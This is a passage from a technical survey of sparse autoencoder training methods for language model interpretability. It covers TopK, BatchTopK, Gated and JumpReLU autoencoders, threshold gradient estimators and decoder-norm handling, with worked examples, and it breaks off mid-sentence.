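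Later work weakens the case for that advice. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, average the error over every number of latents from 1 to $K$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ uses only the $j$ largest activations. Since each reconstruction adds one vector to the one before, a running sum yields all of them in one pass. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and $K = 128$, their single autoencoder matched or beat separate TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained at 32, 64 and 128. Computing the error at only every eighth value of $j$ worked equally well.

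When ordinary TopK autoencoders trained with $k = 128$ were run with $k = 32$, many latents almost stopped firing because they had rarely ranked near the top. Training with the new loss kept far more latents in use. Autoencoders trained this way had almost the same automatic interpretability score at 128 active latents as at 32, while ordinary TopK autoencoders scored lower at 128. These results cover one subject model, and no person checked the scores.

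### One budget for a whole batch

A fixed $k$ gives every token the same number of latents, even if some tokens' activations contain more features than others. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, and suspected that their activations contain more features. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) later found that the intrinsic dimension of language model activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, rose steadily with a token's position in the text.

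BatchTopK, introduced in a July 2024 forum post, *BatchTopK*, directly addresses this problem. It pools the pre-activations of all $n$ tokens in a batch and keeps the largest $nk$. The average is still $k$ active latents per token, but some tokens can have more and others fewer.

Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch has two tokens with four latents each. Token A has pre-activations 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and token B has 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps the two largest for each token, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all eight, three from A and one from B.

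| Rule | Token A keeps | Token B keeps | Squared error, A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 3.0, 1.2 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.97 + 0.05 = 1.02 |
| BatchTopK | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.16 + 0.14 = 0.30 |

The errors are calculated assuming that the decoder vectors are orthogonal and have length one, and that every pre-activation has the correct size, so each dropped latent adds the square of its pre-activation to the error. BatchTopK drops B's 0.3 to keep A's 0.9, which adds 0.09 to the error and removes 0.81. Under these assumptions, no other choice of four latents gives a lower error. Real decoder vectors overlap, so in practice the rule is a good guess but not optimal.

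In the example, TopK keeps a latent with a pre-activation of 0.3 on token B, even though it turns off one at 0.9 on token A. Whether a latent fires depends on its competitors as well as on how well it matches the activation vector. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found two latents that track a token's position in the passage, and they suspected that TopK was turning them off wherever their values were low.

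Bussmann and colleagues checked that the number of active latents in BatchTopK varies between tokens, and found that some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. The marker that opens each text, whose activations contain little information, formed a separate cluster at the low end. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar cluster with a closely related method, though the marker still activated about 10 latents when ideally one would have been enough. His autoencoders also gave progressive codes over a wider range of $k$ than TopK did, presumably because the number of latents for the same token had varied during training.

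A budget of active latents can be too small even if the count varies between tokens. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations near some point vary in at least as many independent directions as there are active latents, an accurate autoencoder must use different sets of latents for neighbouring points. This breaks a smooth structure in the activations into pieces. BatchTopK can give more latents to the tokens that need them, but if the average is too low it can't give enough to all of them. An autoencoder with too strong a sparsity penalty has the same problem, so this is an argument against small budgets, not against TopK itself.

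### A fixed threshold at inference

Unlike TopK, BatchTopK makes a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in the batch. Token B kept one latent when it was batched with token A. If it were batched instead with a token C with pre-activations 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the four largest values would be 0.8, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, and B would keep three. This does little harm in training because batches are large and random, but a researcher who wants to know whether a latent fires on a given word needs an answer that doesn't depend on the rest of the batch.

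Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold once training is over. They record the smallest activation that survives in each batch and average it over many batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $z_{ij}(X)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$. At inference, a latent keeps its full value if it is above $\theta$ and is set to zero otherwise, regardless of what else is in the batch. In the example, the smallest activation kept is 0.8 in the batch of A and B and 0.2 in the batch of B and C, so $\theta$ is their average, 0.5, and B keeps one latent whichever token it is batched with. This minimum is very noisy when a batch has only two tokens. Bussmann and colleagues trained with batches of 4,096 tokens, so at $k = 32$ each batch keeps 131,072 activations, and the smallest of them should barely change from one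 batch to the next.

Switching to a threshold after training has little effect on explained variance. Balagansky and colleagues trained autoencoders with 64 active latents, then ran each one with a fixed count per token and again with a fixed threshold. The threshold raised the explained variance of the BatchTopK autoencoder by 0.0013 and lowered that of the TopK autoencoder from 0.8577 to 0.8511. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trained every autoencoder with exact BatchTopK selection and then ran it with a threshold.

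*MetaSAEs* (2026) counts how often pairs of latents fire on the same token. Batch selection would have made these counts impossible to reproduce, so the paper gives each latent its own threshold, set on 5 million tokens to make the latent fire about as often as it did under BatchTopK.

### Results on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues trained each autoencoder on a billion tokens, with $k$ at 16, 32 and 64. They used widths from 3,072 to 24,576 on GPT-2 Small and a single width of 16,384 on Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK at every value of $k$ on both models. It also did better on delta loss, with a few exceptions across widths on GPT-2 Small.

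How BatchTopK compared with JumpReLU depended on the model. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK had lower squared error and lower delta loss at all three sparsities. On Gemma 2 2B, it again had lower squared error at all three, but lower delta loss only at $k = 16$. At $k = 32$ and $k = 64$, JumpReLU autoencoders preserved the model's predictions better despite reconstructing less accurately.

One possible reason is that BatchTopK applies the same threshold to every latent. That threshold may be too high for some latents and too low for others, and no gradient adjusts it. The experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) lend some support to this explanation. JumpReLU autoencoders there performed better at high L0 than BatchTopK ones, and their learned thresholds spread further apart as L0 rose. This would fit the Gemma results, in which JumpReLU did better at the two higher settings.

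But the evidence is limited. Bussmann and colleagues trained all three kinds of autoencoder at one learning rate, and matched JumpReLU's sparsity only approximately. They did not test whether people could interpret the latents, and assumed that BatchTopK latents would be about as interpretable as TopK latents.

### Sharing the budget across layers

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) shares the budget of active latents between layers instead of tokens. It uses cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a model's MLP layers from their inputs. A latent that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Researchers use these transcoders to trace the steps a model takes to reach a prediction.

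Applying TopK separately in each layer gives easy layers as many latents as hard ones. Zhuo and colleagues instead rank a token's latents across all layers together and keep the top $K$. They score each latent by its pre-activation times the combined length of its decoder vectors, because a latent that writes to many layers can matter more than its pre-activation suggests. They tested this on the 36-layer open model Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 latents per layer and $K = 360$. In the table, the normalised error is an average over layers.

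| Selection rule | L0 | Normalised error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten latents in every layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| One budget per token across layers | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| One budget across layers and batch, in training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% |
| The same, with thresholds at inference | 289 | 29.04% | not given |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |

Sharing the budget across layers lowered the average error by about 2% in relative terms, but the effect varied by layer. Layer 16 received about 14 latents per token, while the last layer received fewer than one. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and worsened by up to 2.2 percentage points in the last nine. The share of influence on a prediction that the researchers could trace entirely through latents rose from 0.577 to 0.617.

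JumpReLU looks far worse in the table, but its L0 stalled above the target of 360 during this run, and two fifths of its latents were dead. Zhuo and colleagues found JumpReLU very sensitive to the penalty coefficient. That supports their complaint about tuning more than it shows which activation function is better.

The BatchTopK variant did slightly better than Zhuo and colleagues' own method during training but clearly worse afterwards, because of its thresholds. They set each latent's threshold to its smallest surviving activation, averaged over the batches in which it fired. For a rare latent, those are the batches in which it was unusually active, so its threshold is too high and it fires too rarely. Bussmann and colleagues' single threshold avoids this particular bias because every batch contributes to it. Matching each latent's firing rate, as in *MetaSAEs*, should avoid it too.

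Even in training, letting the count vary between tokens as well as layers reduced the error by only 0.09 percentage points. But Zhuo and colleagues had discarded tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of which were the first in their sequence. Bussmann and colleagues had found that BatchTopK reduced the number of active latents most on those first tokens, so this comparison probably understates the benefit of a flexible count on unfiltered text.

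## The case for learning a threshold per latent: Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

BatchTopK uses a single threshold for all latents, set only after training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead gave each latent its own threshold and trained it by gradient descent.

A ReLU encoder both detects whether a latent is active and estimates how strongly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that detection needs the L1 penalty, since nothing else keeps the code sparse, but that the penalty only biases the estimate. They therefore looked for an encoder in which the penalty would apply only to detection.

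### Gated autoencoders

A Gated encoder computes two numbers for each latent. With $v$ for the latent's encoder vector and $\bar{x} = x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}$, they are

$$g = v\cdot\bar{x} + b_{\mathrm{gate}}, \qquad m = e^{r}\,(v\cdot\bar{x}) + b_{\mathrm{mag}}$$

The latent fires when $g$ is positive, and its activation is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(m)$. Because $g$ and $m$ use the same encoder vector and differ only in scale and bias, the design adds just two parameters per latent.

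The gate opens when $v\cdot\bar{x} > -b_{\mathrm{gate}}$. Because of the sharing, this is the same condition as $m > b_{\mathrm{mag}} - e^{r} b_{\mathrm{gate}}$. A Gated encoder is therefore an ordinary encoder in which each latent has its own threshold, $\theta = b_{\mathrm{mag}} - e^{r} b_{\mathrm{gate}}$.

The gate is hard to train because an on/off switch has no slope, so the squared error gives its bias no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues work around this with a loss of three terms:

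$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(g_i) + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\mathrm{frozen}}(\mathrm{ReLU}(g))\rVert_2^2$$

The L1 penalty applies to the gate values. The last term is an auxiliary loss for reconstructing $x$ from the gate values alone, which trains the gates to open when this improves the reconstruction. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it never changes the decoder vectors. The penalty still shrinks the gate values, but this does little harm because they only determine whether a latent fires.

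Running the decoder twice raises the compute for a training step by about 50%, so the team gave its ReLU baselines 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair. The Gated autoencoders still reached the same recovered loss with about half as many active latents at many sites in the open models Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They also showed no shrinkage.

Two further experiments on a one-layer model help explain the gain. In one, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained ReLU autoencoder and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated autoencoder. In the other, they let the auxiliary task update the decoder, and the results got worse. These results suggest that the L1 penalty also spoils the directions an autoencoder learns, which Gao and colleagues' frozen-set experiment had left open. But worse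 directions may not explain the whole gap, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning a ReLU autoencoder's weakest activations might close part of it.

### JumpReLU and its missing gradient

In July 2024 Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, kept the threshold and dropped the gate, the L1 penalty and the auxiliary task. Let $\pi_i$ be the pre-activation of latent $i$, and let $H$ be the step function, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The activation is

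$$z_i = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(\pi_i) = \pi_i\, H(\pi_i - \theta_i)$$

and the loss charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for every latent that fires:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(\pi_i - \theta_i)$$

The sum is the number of active latents, for which the L1 penalty was a proxy. For a single latent with a true activation of $a$, firing adds $\lambda$ to the loss and removes a squared error of $a^2$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.04$ the threshold is 0.2, the same as for an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.4$. The new penalty leaves true activations of 1.0 and 0.3 unchanged, whereas the L1 penalty shrinks them to 0.8 and 0.1. Both penalties set an activation of 0.15 to zero.

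Gradient descent cannot find this threshold directly, because $\theta$ appears only inside step functions. Moving it from 0.200 to 0.201 affects a token only if the pre-activation lies between those values. So for practically every token, both the squared error and the penalty have zero gradient in $\theta$.

The penalty gives the encoder and decoder no gradient either, but they can learn from the squared error alone, as in TopK, while the threshold has no other training signal.

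### Differentiating the average

For one token, the loss is a staircase in $\theta$. Averaged over all tokens it is smooth, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues differentiate this average.

Suppose the threshold of one latent rises by a tiny amount $\delta$. The latent switches off on a share $p(\theta)\,\delta$ of tokens, where $p$ is the probability density of its pre-activation. Each of these tokens saves the price $\lambda$ but loses the latent's contribution to the reconstruction. Let $r$ be the part of $x$ that the decoder bias and the other latents leave unexplained, and let the decoder vector $w$ have length one. Switching the latent off changes the squared error from $\lVert r - \theta w\rVert^2$ to $\lVert r\rVert^2$, an increase of $2\theta\, w\cdot r - \theta^2$. Hence

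$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{d\theta} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\theta\, w\cdot r - \theta^2 \,\big|\, \pi = \theta\,\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p(\theta)$$

The threshold stops changing when the bracket is zero. At that point, a latent that only just fires reduces the squared error by $\lambda$ on average, which equals the penalty for firing.

A trainer has to estimate this from a batch, in which no token sits exactly on the threshold. The solution is to use the tokens that come close. Statisticians estimate probability densities in much the same way, by counting the samples in a small window and dividing by its width. JumpReLU training does this through two invented derivatives:

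$$\frac{\tilde\partial}{\tilde\partial\theta}\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(\pi) := -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\tilde\partial}{\tilde\partial\theta}\,H(\pi-\theta) := -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $K$ is 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and 0 elsewhere, so the derivatives are nonzero only in a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on the threshold. When the threshold rises past a token's pre-activation, the activation drops by $\theta$ and the count drops by one. The formulas spread these drops evenly over the window. This method is called a straight-through estimator. The autoencoder computes its output with the true step function and uses the substitute derivatives only to compute gradients.

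By the chain rule, a token inside the window contributes

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(2\theta\, w\cdot(x-\hat{x}) - \lambda\Big)$$

to the gradient, and a token outside it contributes nothing. Averaging over a batch of $N$ tokens gives the density estimate. The number of tokens in the window divided by $N\varepsilon$ approximates $p(\theta)$, and the mean of the bracket over those tokens approximates the bracket in the exact formula.

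The averaging restores the $-\theta^2$ term, which seems to be missing. Just below the threshold, the latent is off, so $x - \hat{x}$ equals $r$. Just above it, the latent is on, so $x - \hat{x}$ equals $r - \theta w$ and the first term in the bracket is smaller by $2\theta^2$. If the window holds equal numbers of inputs below and above the threshold, the average reduction is $\theta^2$.

### One training step

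Rajamanoharan and colleagues scale the activation vectors to a mean squared length of 1 and start with both $\theta$ and $\varepsilon$ at 0.001. The window then runs from 0.0005 to 0.0015, and the factor $1/\varepsilon$ is 1,000.

As an example, let $\lambda = 0.001$ and suppose that two of the 4,096 tokens in a batch fall inside one latent's window. Suppose also that the latent is accurate, meaning that the error along $w$ equals the latent's pre-activation when it is off and is zero when it is on. The table gives each token's contribution at the starting threshold and at a much higher one.

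| θ | Pre-activation | Latent | w·(x − x̂) | 2θ w·(x − x̂) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 | off | 0.0008 | 0.0000016 | −0.998 |
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | on | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0498 | off | 0.0498 | 0.00498 | +3.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.0502 | on | 0 | 0 | −1 |

At the starting threshold, the contributions add up to about −2, and dividing by 4,096 gives a gradient of −0.0005. The gradient is negative, so gradient descent raises the threshold. This is the right direction, because a latent this weak reduces the squared error by about 0.000001 but adds 0.001 to the sparsity penalty. At a threshold of 0.05, the gradient is +0.0007, so the threshold falls. The error reduction and the penalty balance near $\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 0.032.

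The code trains $\log\theta$, which keeps the threshold positive. It also sets negative pre-activations to zero before applying the threshold, since they could otherwise fall within the window of a very low threshold.

A small $\varepsilon$ makes the gradient noisy because few tokens fall in the window, while a large one makes it biased because the window includes tokens far from the threshold. DeepMind's researchers tried several widths and found that 0.001 worked across models and layers. In the discussion of their announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, they wrote that hardly any activations land in the window at that width, even for the latents that fire most. They thought training still succeeds because the threshold moves so little at each step that the noise averages out. Larger batches did not particularly help. They suspected that the window was too narrow for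 some latents and too wide for others, but had no reliable way to adapt it during training.

### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They trained on the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs at three depths, with 131,072 latents and 8 billion tokens per autoencoder. On their main measure, delta loss at a given L0, JumpReLU consistently beat Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK.

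JumpReLU's lead over Gated must come from training, because both encoders compute the same function. When DeepMind's researchers replaced JumpReLU's L0 penalty with an L1 penalty, its tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction got worse, and they recalled that it was not significantly better than Gated's.

JumpReLU's practical advantages over TopK were at least as important as its small gain in fidelity. It needs no sorting and no auxiliary loss, and few of its latents died even without a remedy for dead latents. One of the two Gated recipes in the comparison lost around 40% of its latents at the middle depth. JumpReLU had more latents than Gated that fire on over 10% of tokens, though no more than TopK, and even in the worst case there were fewer than 80 of them among 131,072. Five people rated 405 latents without knowing which method had produced them and found all three kinds about equally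 interpretable.

The team called JumpReLU a "mild improvement" and noted that the published evidence came from one model. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also criticizes the comparison because the team picked the JumpReLU autoencoders closest to a desired sparsity, and so compared autoencoders whose sparsity differed significantly. This is a fair objection to the ratings, for which the team chose autoencoders with L0 nearest to 20, 75 and 150. It applies less to the fidelity results, which compare whole curves. DeepMind was confident enough in the method to use it a month later for an entire open suite of autoencoders, described in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024).

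### Aiming at a chosen count

The same critics complain that people training JumpReLU autoencoders still have to search for the right $\lambda$. The 2024 paper had already partly addressed this. Because the estimator supplies a gradient for the count, the loss can penalise the count's distance from a target $L^\star$ instead of the count itself. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried the penalty $\lambda\,(\lVert z\rVert_0/L^\star - 1)^2$ at one site in Gemma 2 9B, with $\lambda = 1$. The autoencoders finished close to their targets, with about the same tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity as before.

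McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, made a rescaled version their main sparsity penalty:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\,\big(\lVert z\rVert_0 - L^\star\big)^2$$

The derivative with respect to the count $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is $4\lambda\,(\lVert z\rVert_0/L^\star - 1)$, which replaces the constant coefficient $\lambda$ in the threshold's gradient. This new coefficient grows as a token's count rises above the target $L^\star$ and is negative below it, so thresholds fall when too few latents fire.

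The rescaling makes the penalty for each additional active latent depend only on the relative overshoot. Under the 2024 version, this penalty is a tenth as large for a token 20% over a target of 100 as for one 20% over a target of 10. That would be awkward for Gemma Scope 2, whose targets range from 10 to 150.

McDougall and colleagues explain the factor $2/L^\star$ by saying that the gradient roughly matches that of the ordinary L0 penalty when the count is twice the target. By the formula, the gradient is four times as large at that count, and the two gradients are equal when the count is 1.25 times the target. A factor of $1/(2L^\star)$ would give the match they describe.

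The penalty also discourages variation between tokens in the number of active latents, which is part of what a learned threshold was supposed to allow. This happens because the penalty applies to each token's own count, and the average of $(\lVert z\rVert_0 - L^\star)^2$ over tokens equals the squared gap between the mean count and the target plus the variance of the count. Applying the penalty to the average count of a batch would avoid this.

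McDougall and colleagues kept the 2024 values of 0.001 for both the window and the starting threshold. They also added a penalty on latents that fire very often, which the estimator makes possible in the same way.

### Why JumpReLU got a name for being hard to train

The other common complaint is that the thresholds take a long time to learn, and L0 targets do not fix this. According to *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source library SAELens, DeepMind's version takes more tuning and ideally 2 billion tokens or more. The guide advises widening the window if L0 has not started to fall by the end of a run. Zhuo and colleagues had a similar problem with cross-layer transcoders, where L0 stalled above its target.

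DeepMind's settings suggest why thresholds can be slow to learn. The Adam optimiser rescales gradients so that a typical step changes a parameter by about the learning rate, here 0.00007. Raising a threshold from 0.001 to 0.032 means raising its logarithm by about 3.5, which takes some 50,000 steps, or 200 million tokens. This estimate assumes that every batch puts a token in the window and that every gradient pushes the threshold in the same direction. A latent whose window is usually empty needs far longer. DeepMind trained for 8 billion tokens, which left enough time for this, but many smaller groups cannot train for that long.

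Some of the trouble may also come from copying settings between libraries. SAELens' example for DeepMind's version uses a window of 0.01 on inputs scaled to a mean length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. The example's activations have 1,024 dimensions, so its window equals about 0.0003 in DeepMind's units, less than a third of the window DeepMind used.

### Anthropic's variant

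Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, which returned to the tanh penalty, keeps the JumpReLU function but changes most of the rest. The window is 2 units wide, and a small extra loss on latents that do not fire keeps them from dying.

Anthropic describes the main difference from DeepMind's recipe as letting the gradient flow through the estimator to all of the autoencoder's parameters, not just the thresholds. In Anthropic's published formulas, the invented derivative still applies only to the threshold. But the tanh penalty, unlike a count of active latents, has a slope wherever a latent is active. The penalty therefore also trains the encoder and decoder, so a latent can become sparser by changing what it responds to. DeepMind's researchers had tried applying invented derivatives to the other parameters as well, and found that this worked less well than applying them only to the threshold. These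 findings do not necessarily conflict, because the two recipes differ in many other ways.

In the same units, Anthropic's window is about 31 times as wide as DeepMind's at $n = 4{,}096$. The raw ratio is 2,000, but Anthropic scales its inputs to a mean length of $\sqrt{n}$ and DeepMind scales them to about 1. Anthropic's inputs are therefore 64 times longer at this size, and its window corresponds to $2/64 = 0.031$ in DeepMind's units. At other sizes the adjusted ratio is $2{,}000/\sqrt{n}$. This assumes encoder vectors of equal length. Anthropic's start out much shorter, so early in training its window is even wider relative to the pre-activations.

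As a rough calculation, suppose a latent's pre-activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/64 in DeepMind's units, and its threshold lies three standard deviations above the mean. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, DeepMind's window would contain about one token and Anthropic's about 93. The wider window gives a much steadier gradient but a more biased one, because over 90% of those 93 tokens lie below the threshold and the density estimate requires the two sides to balance.

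Anthropic raises the sparsity weight linearly over the whole run, so L0 falls to its final value. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that this is safer than starting with a low L0 and raising it. It tested BatchTopK autoencoders on artificial data with an average of 11 active features. Autoencoders whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features, while those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

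Anthropic published no benchmarks for the recipe and had not extensively tested its individual choices. The starting threshold is also ambiguous. In Anthropic's notes, the logarithm of the threshold starts at 0.1, which would make the threshold itself about 1.1, but SAELens starts the threshold at 0.1.

### The SAELens replication

SAELens's developers added Anthropic's recipe to their library and describe it as "a bit easier to train" than DeepMind's, but with more settings to choose. OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models*, another open library's documentation, also lists Anthropic's window of 2 as its default.

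The benchmarks come from *Sparse but Wrong*, whose co-author David Chanin also helped develop SAELens. On artificial data with 50 features, again with 11 active on average, a wide range of sparsity weights produced autoencoders with an L0 close to 11. If language models also have a natural number of active features, this is useful because a trainer who chooses a somewhat wrong weight still ends up near the right count. But it also makes other counts hard to reach by adjusting the weight, and the quadratic penalty is meant for reaching those.

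The researchers trained BatchTopK and Anthropic-style JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens for each, half of what SAELens recommends for DeepMind's version of JumpReLU. They then tested them on a sparse probing benchmark of more than 100 tasks, which measures how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept from a few latents (here, 16). The two methods scored about the same at low L0, but JumpReLU scored much better at high L0. The researchers suspect this is because JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent.

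These results support learned thresholds over a shared one, at least for autoencoders with many active latents. The comparison did not include DeepMind's version, so it does not show that Anthropic's recipe produces better autoencoders than DeepMind's. It also does not show which of Anthropic's changes makes training easier. The wider window is a plausible candidate, since SAELens recommends widening it when DeepMind's version stalls.

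## Decoder norms: constrain them or count them in the penalty

Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe, like its ReLU recipe of April 2024, multiplies each activation by the norm of its decoder vector before penalising it. This closes a loophole in the L1 penalty that Bricken and colleagues had closed by holding every decoder vector at a norm of one.

### The loophole

Suppose a latent has an activation of $z = 2$ and a decoder vector $w$ of length one, and the penalty coefficient is $\lambda = 0.1$. The latent adds $2w$ to the reconstruction and 0.2 to the penalty. If we multiply the decoder vector by 10 and divide the latent's encoder vector and bias by 10, the activation falls to 0.2, but the latent still contributes $0.2 \times 10w = 2w$. It also fires on the same tokens, because dividing a pre-activation by 10 does not change its sign. But its penalty falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and repeating the rescaling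 would reduce it to 0.002.

If the decoder vectors can grow freely, $\lambda$ no longer controls sparsity. Let $\rho$ be the length of the decoder vector and $u = \rho z$ the length of the latent's contribution. The penalty $\lambda z$ equals $(\lambda/\rho)\,u$, so the latent's effective coefficient is $\lambda/\rho$, which shrinks as $\rho$ grows. With a single latent, the best contribution is too small by $\lambda/(2\rho)$, and the latent stays off when its correct contribution is smaller than $\lambda/(2\rho)$.

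| Decoder length | Activation | Contribution | L1 penalty | Shrinkage and firing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |

The shrinkage disappears, but so does the pressure to be sparse, because a latent with a decoder vector of length 100 fires on almost any trace of a direction.

Shrinkage causes gradient descent to exploit the loophole. When the decoder vector $w$ has length one, the best activation $z$ leaves an error of $\lambda/2$ along $w$, so the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$ is $-2z \cdot \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,w = -\lambda z\,w$. Each token on which the latent fires therefore lengthens $w$ slightly. The effect weakens as $w$ grows but never reaches zero. It is also stronger for latents with a higher average activation, so effective penalties would end up differing between latents.

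### Holding the vectors at length one

Limits on decoder length are older than autoencoders for language models. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) describes sparse coding for images that limits decoder vectors to a length of at most one. With an L1 penalty, this is nearly the same as requiring a length of exactly one, because the decoder vectors of useful latents grow until they reach the limit. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Anthropic suggested the upper limit in early 2024 as a way to tell productive directions from unproductive ones, but they kept the length fixed at one for simplicity.

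With the refinement that Bricken and colleagues added, each training step treats a decoder vector $w$ as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to $w$.
2. Subtract the part parallel to $w$, leaving $g_\perp = g - (g \cdot w)\,w$.
3. Pass $g_\perp$ to the Adam optimiser, which updates $w$.
4. Divide $w$ by its new length.

At first they skipped the second step, which removes the part of the gradient parallel to the decoder vector. Under Adam, that part can rotate the vector as well as lengthen it, because Adam rescales each coordinate by the typical size of its own gradient. Renormalising afterwards cancels the change in length but leaves the rotation.

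For example, let $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and suppose a plain gradient step would only lengthen $w$. Adam's first step increases both coordinates by the learning rate, here 0.01, which gives $(0.61, 0.81)$. Renormalising gives about $(0.602, 0.799)$, so the vector has turned towards the diagonal even though the gradient had no component perpendicular to $w$. If the component parallel to $w$ is removed first, the gradient is zero and the vector does not move.

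Bricken and colleagues found that removing the part of the gradient parallel to each decoder vector gave a "small but real" reduction in total loss, though they published no controlled comparison. The decoder vectors still need to be renormalised after the update, because Adam's rescaling can give a perpendicular gradient a parallel component.

He, Shu and colleagues (2024) conjecture in *Llama Scope* that the subtraction makes training less efficient by adding noise to Adam's momentum, its running average of past gradients. This could happen because $w$ changes direction during training, so the averaged gradients were perpendicular to earlier versions of $w$ and not to the current one.

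Another approach builds the constraint into the decoder. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reconstructs with $w/\max(\lVert w\rVert_2, \gamma)$, where the small constant $\gamma$ prevents division by zero. Differentiating through this formula removes the part of the gradient parallel to $w$, and the vector used for reconstruction has length one unless $w$ is shorter than $\gamma$.

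*PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to networks trained on physics equations, uses ordinary renormalisation after each step, partly to make activations easier to interpret. When all decoder vectors have length one, a larger activation always means a larger contribution.

### Counting the norm in the penalty

Under Anthropic's penalty, which leaves the lengths free and charges each latent $\lambda z_i \lVert w_i\rVert_2$, rescaling gains nothing. Multiplying a decoder vector by any positive $c$ and dividing its latent by $c$ leaves the weighted activation unchanged:

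$$\frac{z_i}{c}\,\lVert c\,w_i\rVert_2 = z_i \lVert w_i\rVert_2$$

In the example, the penalty is $0.1 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.2$ before the rescaling and $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 0.2$ after it.

The gradient also shows that no decoder vector length is better than any other. Shrinkage still contributes a gradient of $-\lambda z\,w$ at length one, which would lengthen the vector, but the new penalty contributes $+\lambda z\,w$ and the two cancel.

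For a ReLU autoencoder, the two remedies amount to the same loss in different coordinates. Write $a_i = z_i\lVert w_i\rVert_2$ for the size of a latent's contribution and $d_i = w_i/\lVert w_i\rVert_2$ for its direction. The weighted loss becomes

$$\Big\lVert x - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_i a_i d_i\Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

which is the baseline loss with decoder vectors of length one. Every autoencoder with free norms has a counterpart with unit norms that makes the same reconstructions, activates the same latents and has the same loss. The best achievable loss is therefore identical, and only the path that training takes can differ.

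Constraining decoder norms and counting them in the penalty lead to different training paths, because Adam's typical step is about the size of the learning rate regardless of the vector's length. A sideways step of a given size turns a vector of length 0.1 about ten times as far as a vector of length 1, so free norms give each latent its own effective learning rate. Anthropic starts its decoder vectors at a length of about 0.1, so at the same learning rate they would initially turn much faster than unit vectors. This may be why the choice matters in practice, but no published experiment tests the explanation directly.

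### Folding the norms away after training

Raw activations are hard to compare when decoder norms are unconstrained. Setting a latent to 5 adds a vector of length 5 if its decoder vector has length 1, but a vector of length 0.5 if its decoder vector has length 0.1. The 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* therefore recommends recording decoder norms when comparing autoencoders.

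Anthropic avoids the problem by converting each trained autoencoder into its unit-norm counterpart. With $v_i$ for a latent's encoder vector, the conversion is

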